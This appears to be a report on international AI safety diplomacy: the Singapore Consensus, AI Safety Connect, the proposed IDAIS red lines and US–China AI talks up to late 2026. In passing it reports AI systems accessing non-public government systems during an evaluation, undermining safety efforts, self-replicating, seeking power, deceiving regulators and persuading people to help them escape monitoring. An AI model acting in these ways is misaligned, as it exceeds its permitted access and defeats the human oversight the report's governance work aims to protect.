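The Singapore Conference on AI comes closer to an official process because a government convenes it. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there for an "international scientific exchange" on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the outcome of the meeting, describes how it was drafted. A planning committee of eight experts wrote a first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and public bodies such as NIST. The committee sent it to all participants, revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, and aimed to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed.

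The drafters sorted research into three areas:

- Risk assessment measures how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes audits, benchmarks, forecasts, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying that it does so.
- Control means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. In 2025 this area also included watching the wider AI ecosystem and preparing society for disruption.

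The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can belong to development or control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system.

The Singapore Consensus also identifies research that competitors could share without harming themselves. Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information because a crash harms the whole industry, and the paper argues that AI companies and governments would likewise benefit from common risk thresholds and verification methods. It excludes policy research, which probably helped people from rival countries to agree, much as the ban on policy recommendations had helped governments to commission the International AI Safety Report.

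The listed contributors wrote the Singapore Consensus in an individual capacity, and nobody signed it on behalf of a government or company. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories, and employees of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. By the usual definition, the exchange was a Track 1.5 meeting, although its host was also one of the governments it was meant to inform.

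A second exchange followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report by the same group on managing the risks of AI agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it.

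Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed in 2026, but no Chinese company reviewed that year's International AI Safety Report. No American federal official appears among the contributors in either year.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", but it adds a note that sorts the research by policy area, such as child safety, biological security and loss of control. An official responsible for one of these areas can now find the relevant priorities without reading the whole text.

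There is good evidence that the Singapore Consensus drew on the International AI Safety Report, which it names as a source and model. The evidence that the Consensus has influenced governments in turn is weaker. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who co-chairs the GPAI Council, told an audience in New Delhi in February 2026 that updating the Consensus and improving testing tools were priorities for the coming year, and the update appeared that July. But Singapore was carrying out its own plan. It would be more persuasive if another government had changed its research budget because of the Consensus.

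### AI Safety Connect

Miailhe and Hodes had earlier co-founded The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. They hold AI Safety Connect at each AI summit and each autumn at the UN General Assembly, so it meets about every six months. The series began in Paris in February 2025 and has since met in New York, New Delhi and New York again. Miailhe plans to hold the next summit edition in Switzerland. The organisers can keep this schedule without an invitation from a host government, and they do not have to persuade ministers to make a special trip.

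Policymakers from Finland, India and Singapore spoke on panels in New York in September 2025, as did people from AI safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore, according to Axios (2025). Chinese specialists could thus share a platform with members of the institutes' network. No American official spoke, and Miailhe told Axios that he wanted the American government to be more publicly supportive.

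Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a one-hour session in New Delhi, where AI Safety Connect had also held a full day of panels, demonstrations and closed workshops. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, asked whether countries should prioritise an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, thought shared incident reporting was the most important thing to build and could lead to such a centre. Teo compared AI safety to aviation, where regulators set the distance between planes on a runway only after long research and testing. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, argued that standards have no effect in a country without an agency to enforce them.

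On the record, the ministers mostly described work that their governments or organisations were already doing. Cormann's proposal built on the OECD-run reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Nine months later, signatories of the Paris Call promised to share information on serious incidents and to consider whether they needed a new mechanism. The two proposals are similar, but there is no evidence that the Paris drafters took the idea from a session in New Delhi. The Venice scientists had also asked for incident reporting in 2024, and the Ditchley signatories had done so before them.

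The closed workshops may be more useful because officials can speak there without defending a public position, but outsiders know little about them. Miailhe said in New Delhi that AI Safety Connect would publish the findings of its private discussions among scientists and senior industry figures.

Miailhe thanked sponsors including the Future of Life Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Donahoe's firm, Sympathico Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sat on the panel and called for slowing the race towards superintelligence. Such overlaps are common at conferences, but they mean that some sponsors' representatives also shaped the discussion.

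The September 2026 edition took place at UN Headquarters. About 300 heads of state, ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers were invited, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Bengio told them that serious danger arises when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. He argued that cybersecurity and human monitoring were not enough protection on their own, since a capable system might persuade a person to help it.

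### How the idea of red lines travelled

It is difficult to prove that an idea has passed from unofficial meetings into official ones. The phrase "red lines", for example, has appeared in both for several years.

At Ditchley Park in October 2023, the signatories recommended "clear red lines" and wanted developers to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They did not define the lines. Anthropic had published the first company safety framework the month before, so the related idea of dangerous-capability thresholds was already public.

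**March 2024, Beijing.** IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a first list, which the signatories expected to extend. Under it, no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
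- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of the five lines concern what a system can do, so a model could cross them without causing harm, and a regulator could in principle test for them before release. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak.

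The Ditchley and Beijing meetings are certainly linked, since the same conveners ran both and many of the same people signed both statements. Their link to official texts is harder to establish.

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul agreed on a description of severe risks. It covers three of the five red lines proposed in Beijing (weapons, self-copying and deception) but not cyberattacks or the pursuit of power. The ministers forbade nothing and planned to work out thresholds, whereas the scientists had proposed prohibitions.

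Supporters of red lines were active around the summit. On 20 May, the day before it opened, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a warning to world leaders from a group of experts that included Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang and several other signatories of the Beijing statement. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI in Beijing, spoke at the summit and called for an international consensus on red lines, according to AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*. Zhipu AI's signature connects the Beijing statement to the companies' commitments.

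This shows that people at the summit knew the idea, but not that they wrote it into the texts. Tse spoke when officials had probably finished most of the drafting, and he cited the interim International AI Safety Report rather than the Beijing statement. Bengio had signed the statement and chaired the report, so the ministers may have met similar ideas through either document. The companies' commitments have a better-documented source in the frameworks that three of the signatories had already published. The Seoul texts came after the Beijing statement, which could have influenced them through some of these people or documents, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

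In September 2024, the Venice scientists cited the Beijing list of red lines by name and added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that would show a model was getting close to a red line. The Singapore Consensus then listed technical red lines or risk thresholds among the subjects for future research on audits and benchmarks. Six of the eight members of its planning committee had signed an IDAIS statement, so they plausibly brought the idea with them. In July 2025, the Shanghai signatories called for red lines that others could verify.

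ITU, a UN agency, also cited the Ditchley and Beijing statements in footnotes to its 2025 AI governance report. This is firm evidence that the agency's staff, or experts writing for it, used the documents, but the citations do not commit any government.

In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported. Signatories of the letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, wanted the lines to be "clear and verifiable" and to build on existing frameworks and voluntary company commitments. Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa mentioned the initiative in her opening remarks at the assembly.

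The Call had strong links to IDAIS, with both people and wording passing from one unofficial project to another. According to The Verge Today, the French centre CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI led the Call. CHAI, which Russell founded, had been a partner at Ditchley. Russell, Bengio and the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng supported the Call after signing IDAIS statements. AI Safety Connect, whose founders had co-founded The Future Society, held a panel on red lines at its New York meeting that same month.

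In July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research body that reports on UN meetings. He was now using the scientists' term "red lines" for one of his own goals, ten months after campaigners had launched the Call at the General Assembly.

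The Call probably helped make the term "red lines" familiar at the UN, and Bengio co-chairs the scientific panel that presented its findings at the same meeting. But diplomats used the term long before anyone applied it to AI, and Guterres may have heard it from governments or his own staff. Only his advisers or an early draft of the speech could confirm where he got it. Even with his support, only governments can agree on a binding ban.

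Their views were far apart in September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban matches part of one Beijing red line. It might be the easiest to agree on because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing these weapons by any means.

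Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that, in response, Britain and France wanted public authorities to take a larger role, and China's ambassador called for stronger rules and emergency mechanisms. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and preferred that governments build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. In early December, less than a month before the Call's deadline, countries had no general agreement on red lines.

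Meanwhile, AI systems had moved closer to the red lines. The Shanghai signatories wrote in 2025 that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The London signatories wrote in 2026 that the most advanced systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system. A prohibition is easier to agree on before anyone has built what it forbids, so the delay has probably made the original list harder to adopt.

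### Objections and replies

One objection is that the scientists selected themselves. The same conveners have led every IDAIS meeting, and people who doubt that advanced AI is an extreme danger have little reason to attend. The three groups also share many members. Eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee have signed IDAIS statements, and Miailhe, Hodes and a researcher from the Safe AI Forum contributed to the 2026 Consensus. So when the three groups agree, governments are largely hearing from the same people.

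Of these meetings, the Singapore process makes it hardest for a few people to control the text, although the organisers still choose whom to invite. They sent the draft to more than 100 participants and revised it repeatedly. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the Consensus as a "living document" that remains open to comments. IDAIS has signatories from companies and public bodies as well as universities. Its main strength is that Chinese and Western scientists sign the same text, which might be impossible in a larger and more varied group.

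Poorer countries have little voice in these meetings. No signatory of the first four IDAIS statements gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries took part in none of the main AI governance initiatives, and that only seven, all rich, took part in every one.

The gap affects the substance as well as the guest lists. Governments put capacity building ahead of safety in the UN consultations of 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Scientists who put severe risk first are therefore addressing governments with different priorities. The Beijing proposal to make market access depend on an international audit would also be hardest on countries without a regulator, the problem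 Malaysia's minister described in New Delhi.

Miailhe and Hodes say they founded AI Safety Connect partly to involve the "global majority", the countries outside the rich West. In New Delhi they worked with an Indian charity, the Digital Empowerment Foundation. Their panel included a World Bank vice-president, who argued that developing countries need help with safety before they deploy AI systems widely. In 2026 the Singapore contributors included an official from India's technology ministry and someone from the UN Development Programme. The London scientists asked governments to pay particular attention to regions with weak biosecurity. These are small steps, and 13 countries is still a narrow base for a global consensus.

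Critics also find the texts too general to act on. Futurism called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might arise. The organisers have partly addressed this criticism by becoming more specific. The Beijing signatories turned Ditchley's undefined red lines into a list, and the London signatories proposed measures that a ministry could start work on, such as screening DNA orders. The Singapore Consensus identifies the research that would make a red line testable.

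In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Tsinghua scholar who contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can jointly decide which abilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics, because somebody must still decide where to draw the red lines. Scientists can tell governments how close a model is to a red line, but they cannot make the United States and China agree on where that line should be.

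## United States–China talks on AI: from unofficial meetings to leaders' agreements

Most of the companies that build the leading AI models are American or Chinese, so a red line that only one of the two countries accepted would achieve little. The two governments talk directly as well as through the AI summits. American and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss AI since 2019, officials held a first round of talks in May 2024, and in 2026 the two presidents discussed the subject at three summits. Some people who took part in the unofficial talks believe those talks made the leaders' agreements possible.

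### Two timelines

| | Unofficial talks | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Brookings and Tsinghua University start a dialogue on military AI (2019) | No government dialogue on AI |
| 2023 | North American companies meet Chinese experts in Geneva (July, October); first China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Presidents agree near San Francisco to start talks on AI (November) |
| 2024 | Second Track 1.5 Dialogue (June) | Government talks in Geneva (May); presidents' statement in Lima on nuclear weapons (November) |
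| 2025 | National Committee's eighth dialogue on the digital economy (October) | No government dialogue on AI |
| 2026 | Track 2 meetings in Shanghai and Beijing (summer); third Track 1.5 Dialogue (August) | Summits in Beijing (May), Washington (September) and Shenzhen (November) |

The dialogue on military AI is the oldest of these. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) started it, and retired officers, former diplomats and scholars have taken part. In the thirteenth round, participants explored how AI might affect nuclear weapons, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. In this case the experts were building on what the presidents had already agreed in Lima.

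AI companies joined the unofficial talks in 2023. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had met twice in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings. Large Chinese technology companies such as Baidu and Tencent did not attend, so the Western developers were talking to scholars. According to the newspaper, the American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, and some of the proposals fed into discussions around the Bletchley Park summit. The newspaper relied on unnamed participants, and outsiders cannot compare the proposals with the Bletchley Declaration without seeing their text.

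The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, has organised exchanges since 1972 and runs several Track 2 dialogues. Its dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, with the China-U.S. Green Fund as its partner. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed semiconductors and other subjects off the record. They then published a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes AI in a wider dialogue on economics.

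Other dialogues publish nothing. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told the American broadcaster NPR that people are more candid when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* includes her interview and those of three other participants in such talks.

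Of the unofficial meetings, the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue is closest to government, at least on the Chinese side. The International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages the party's foreign relations, hosts it with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. About 40 people attended the third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, listed officials from Chinese ministries and local governments, scholars, and figures from American "strategic and business circles". Neither the newspaper nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) named a serving American official. The day before the meeting, Wang Huning, one of China's highest-ranking leaders, received the American delegates. The Americans had access to the Chinese leadership, but it is not clear who in Washington would act on what they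 heard.

The Beijing talks covered AI along with trade, health care and food security. Participants said both countries should carry out what the presidents had already agreed. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that the format helps the two sides understand the leaders' consensus and turn it into action. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, thought it could also bring workable proposals to the departments that make decisions. Neither news report describes such a proposal on AI.

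The official talks started later, and scholars at Fudan University trace them to the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, officials from the two governments met in Geneva for their first discussion of AI. They published separate accounts and no joint text. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the Geneva meeting as "setting up the table".

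Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed. AI Safety in China describes the period between the Geneva talks and May 2026 as a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The unofficial dialogues kept meeting throughout, and for much of that time they were the only regular place where Americans and Chinese discussed AI risks with each other.

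### From trade talks to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the first round would take place before Xi's visit to the United States.

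The AI dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during a trade negotiation. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the proposal as the forerunner of what the presidents announced a few days later.

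Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results as the visit ended. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

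The White House uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. The term usually means a system far more capable than any person, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had recently proposed "super intelligence" instead on social media. The American text therefore establishes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' passages on AI together, and they are almost identical apart from the name.

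| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Relation to global governance | Separate from it, according to Michael Kratsios | A path towards it, with the UN at the centre |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese government continued to write "AI". Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reported a foreign ministry spokesperson's statement that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American phrase. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that China had neither confirmed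 nor denied Trump's account of Xi's opinion. The difference in terms matters mainly because neither government has publicly defined which systems and incidents the terms cover.

They disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after Xi left, Guo called the same talks an "important pathway" for global AI and said that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China is also recruiting members for its own AI organisation. The two officials could both support the dialogue because its founding text is so short.

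The two countries' concerns also differ. Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside governments. Xi agreed in Washington on preventing misuse, but he also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was presumably referring to American export controls on chips, which the United States did not put on the agenda of the AI dialogue.

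The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which China listed separately from its eight outcomes, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). An AI incident that looked like an attack might concern both the new channel and the military one, and the governments have not said which one officials should use in that case.

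### Shenzhen: humans in military decisions

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had described his hopes for the AI dialogue in a speech to the National Committee in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

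After the meeting, Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent gave two versions of the rule in the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word that Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but does not meaningfully control it. The Shenzhen understanding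 therefore covers many more situations than the Lima statement but requires less human control in each.

The evidence for it is also thinner. When Bessent spoke, the American government had not yet published its own account of the talks, according to NDTV, and the Chinese account promised greater co-operation on AI in general terms. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's rule, but the newspaper mentions no commitment on military decisions, and China would not usually leave an American minister to announce a major military undertaking. Until China confirms the rule or the two governments publish a text, the evidence for it is Bessent's account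 of a conversation.

On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He may have had domestic reasons for the change of tone, as he had just replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technical outages in the United States.

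He combined the promise with a firm line on competition, saying that American companies would not build data centres abroad and that China would get older chips at most. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, concluded that the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If Cui is right, the Chinese government has to decide whether shared safety rules are worth having when the country proposing them also limits China's access to the technology.

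The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also issued a declaration in Shenzhen, agreeing to talk about reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reports of the declaration do not mention AI, although a nuclear dialogue would be an obvious place to develop the Lima statement and invite Russia to accept it.

### What has happened since the announcements

In September both governments announced another exchange for November. As of 17 November they had still not given a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents then talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither government had announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The governments may have treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would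 advance the dialogue, but a conversation between two presidents and their ministers could not have covered testing methods in much detail. If they did not, officials either met in private or missed their first deadline.

There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. Bessent described its purpose as swift notification of serious incidents involving either country's models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the start that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

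Christopher LaRoche, writing about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves an alert and no common idea of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. This makes the channel different from the Cold War "red telephone" to which some commentators compared it. Washington and Moscow both knew what a missile launch was, and each could usually detect the other's.

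In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would first have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. American officials would then have had to decide whether it was serious enough to report to China, and Chinese officials whether to believe that it was an accident. The September announcement provides for a line to call on but doesn't settle how any of these steps would work.

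Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thought co-operation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hold back even that. Testing methods are a plausible place to start, since the network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, already compares them.

The two presidents may meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and that they would meet there. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the American hosts had cut down the G20's own agenda and saw Miami mainly as a backdrop for the two presidents. The hosts have also asked the group not to govern AI. Any result on AI in Miami is therefore likely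 to come from the two presidents rather than the G20. AI will have to share their time with chips, critical minerals and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

### Did unofficial talks make the agreements possible?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI. He told NPR that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the same topic at the Track 2 level.

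The dates are compatible with his claim. Experts had been discussing military AI for about five years before Lima, and for most of that time the governments had no talks of their own on AI. The participants had held high office and could speak to people who still did. Someone who attended the talks is also better placed than an outsider to notice when an idea once met with suspicion began to seem normal.

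But Beijing could have received the idea through ordinary diplomacy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In May 2024, Reuters reported that a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva later that month. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing a later agreement, almost certainly the Lima one. So close observers of these talks attribute the same result to different meetings.

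The word "only" is the weakest part of Shanahan's claim. He may well be right that years of private discussion made Chinese specialists familiar with the idea, so that they did not treat it as an American trick when diplomats raised it. Jones reached a similar conclusion about the Iran nuclear deal. But while private discussion may well have made agreement easier, the recorded official activity is enough to explain how the proposal itself reached the Chinese government.

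Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave a more exact account of a different agreement, which restored direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries. The talks had stopped in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR, "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Her side then took the ideas back into official channels and negotiated. At their 2023 meeting near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks.

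Beran's evidence is unusually good because she worked for the government that used the dialogue, whereas most testimony about Track 2 comes from people who hoped to influence a government. She can also describe the steps in order. However, she now has some stake in Track 2 as the incoming president of the National Committee, which organises such dialogues.

By her account, though, the ideas originally came from American officials, who used the unofficial meetings to find out what China might accept before they risked an official offer. This is the "trial balloon" that USIP describes. It shows that Track 2 can carry a government's message when official communication has broken down, but not that experts gave the government a new idea. The agreement also concerned military contacts in general, not AI, so it supports Shanahan's claim only by showing that the mechanism exists.

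NPR interviewed both witnesses shortly before the Washington summit about events of 2023 and 2024, not the agreements of 2026. Any claim that unofficial talks contributed to the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding therefore has to rely on resemblance and timing.

The September agreement bears some resemblance to earlier proposals from outside government. Before the talks, the industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* judged that the next phase of talks could not deliver this much. It recommended frequent contact between technical experts in the two governments, without bargaining over concessions. Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice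 had also asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies. The agreement includes a channel for incidents, as Triolo's mechanism presumably would have, but no red lines. However, Bessent's staff could have taken the idea of a channel from the famous Cold War hotline, without any expert's help.

Bessent led the official talks from the Treasury, and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, is responsible for trade. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are mostly security specialists, whose contacts are more likely to be in defence and foreign policy departments. If anything did pass from an unofficial meeting into the New York talks, it seems more likely to have come from the economic dialogues run by CSIS and the National Committee, which Treasury officials have more reason to follow. Bessent's speech to the National Committee shows that there is contact between the Treasury and the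 people involved in these dialogues, but he gave it after the September agreement and used it to explain his policy.

Some Track 2 participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with these dialogues than earlier administrations did. This weakens the case that ideas moved from Track 2 into official talks in 2026, because an idea needs an official willing to take it up. The lower engagement may also reflect that the two governments were talking again. Beran's officials had to go through Track 2 because China had closed direct talks, while Bessent could raise an alert system with He Lifeng in New York.

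In several documented cases, influence ran the other way, from leaders to experts. The Brookings–Tsinghua group took up nuclear weapons on the basis of the Lima statement, and the Track 1.5 Dialogue in August discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. Beran said that the National Committee was planning how to use "whatever the two presidents say together" as an opening for its own next meeting on AI. Official agreements are useful in this way because a sentence from two presidents gives Chinese participants in particular some assurance that they may discuss the subject with Americans.

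### What would settle the question

For the Lima statement, the most useful records would be the agendas and notes of the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds before November 2024. They could show whether participants discussed human control of nuclear decisions, who proposed it and, if the Chinese side objected, when it stopped. A researcher would then need a memorandum in which a participant reported the discussion to officials, and the instructions each government gave its negotiators. The strongest evidence would be a change in the Chinese position soon after an unofficial session, with an internal document that gives the session as a reason.

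Some of the American records may become available. The public can request papers from Biden's White House from January 2030, five years after he left office, although officials can withhold classified material for longer. For the incident channel, the key documents are the first draft of the alert proposal that the Americans took to New York and any outside papers its drafters used. People can already request the Treasury's records because it is an ordinary government department, but exemptions for national security and foreign relations may block their release.

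The Chinese files will probably stay closed for much longer. This is a serious gap because the claim is largely about why the Chinese government agreed. All four participants NPR interviewed are Americans. An account from a Chinese official who had prepared Xi for the Lima meeting would be more useful than several more interviews with Americans.

### What the talks can do without leaders

Participants make modest claims about what Track 2 can do now. Scott Kennedy, the China specialist at CSIS who takes part in its economic dialogue, values the talks as a road map that shows each side the other's red lines, how it makes decisions, and how it might react in different scenarios. But he said the dialogues need some support from both governments to work, and that he saw a leadership vacuum. In his view, Track 2 can buy time and prepare for new engagement, but it does not fill that vacuum and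 cannot solve the biggest problems on its own.

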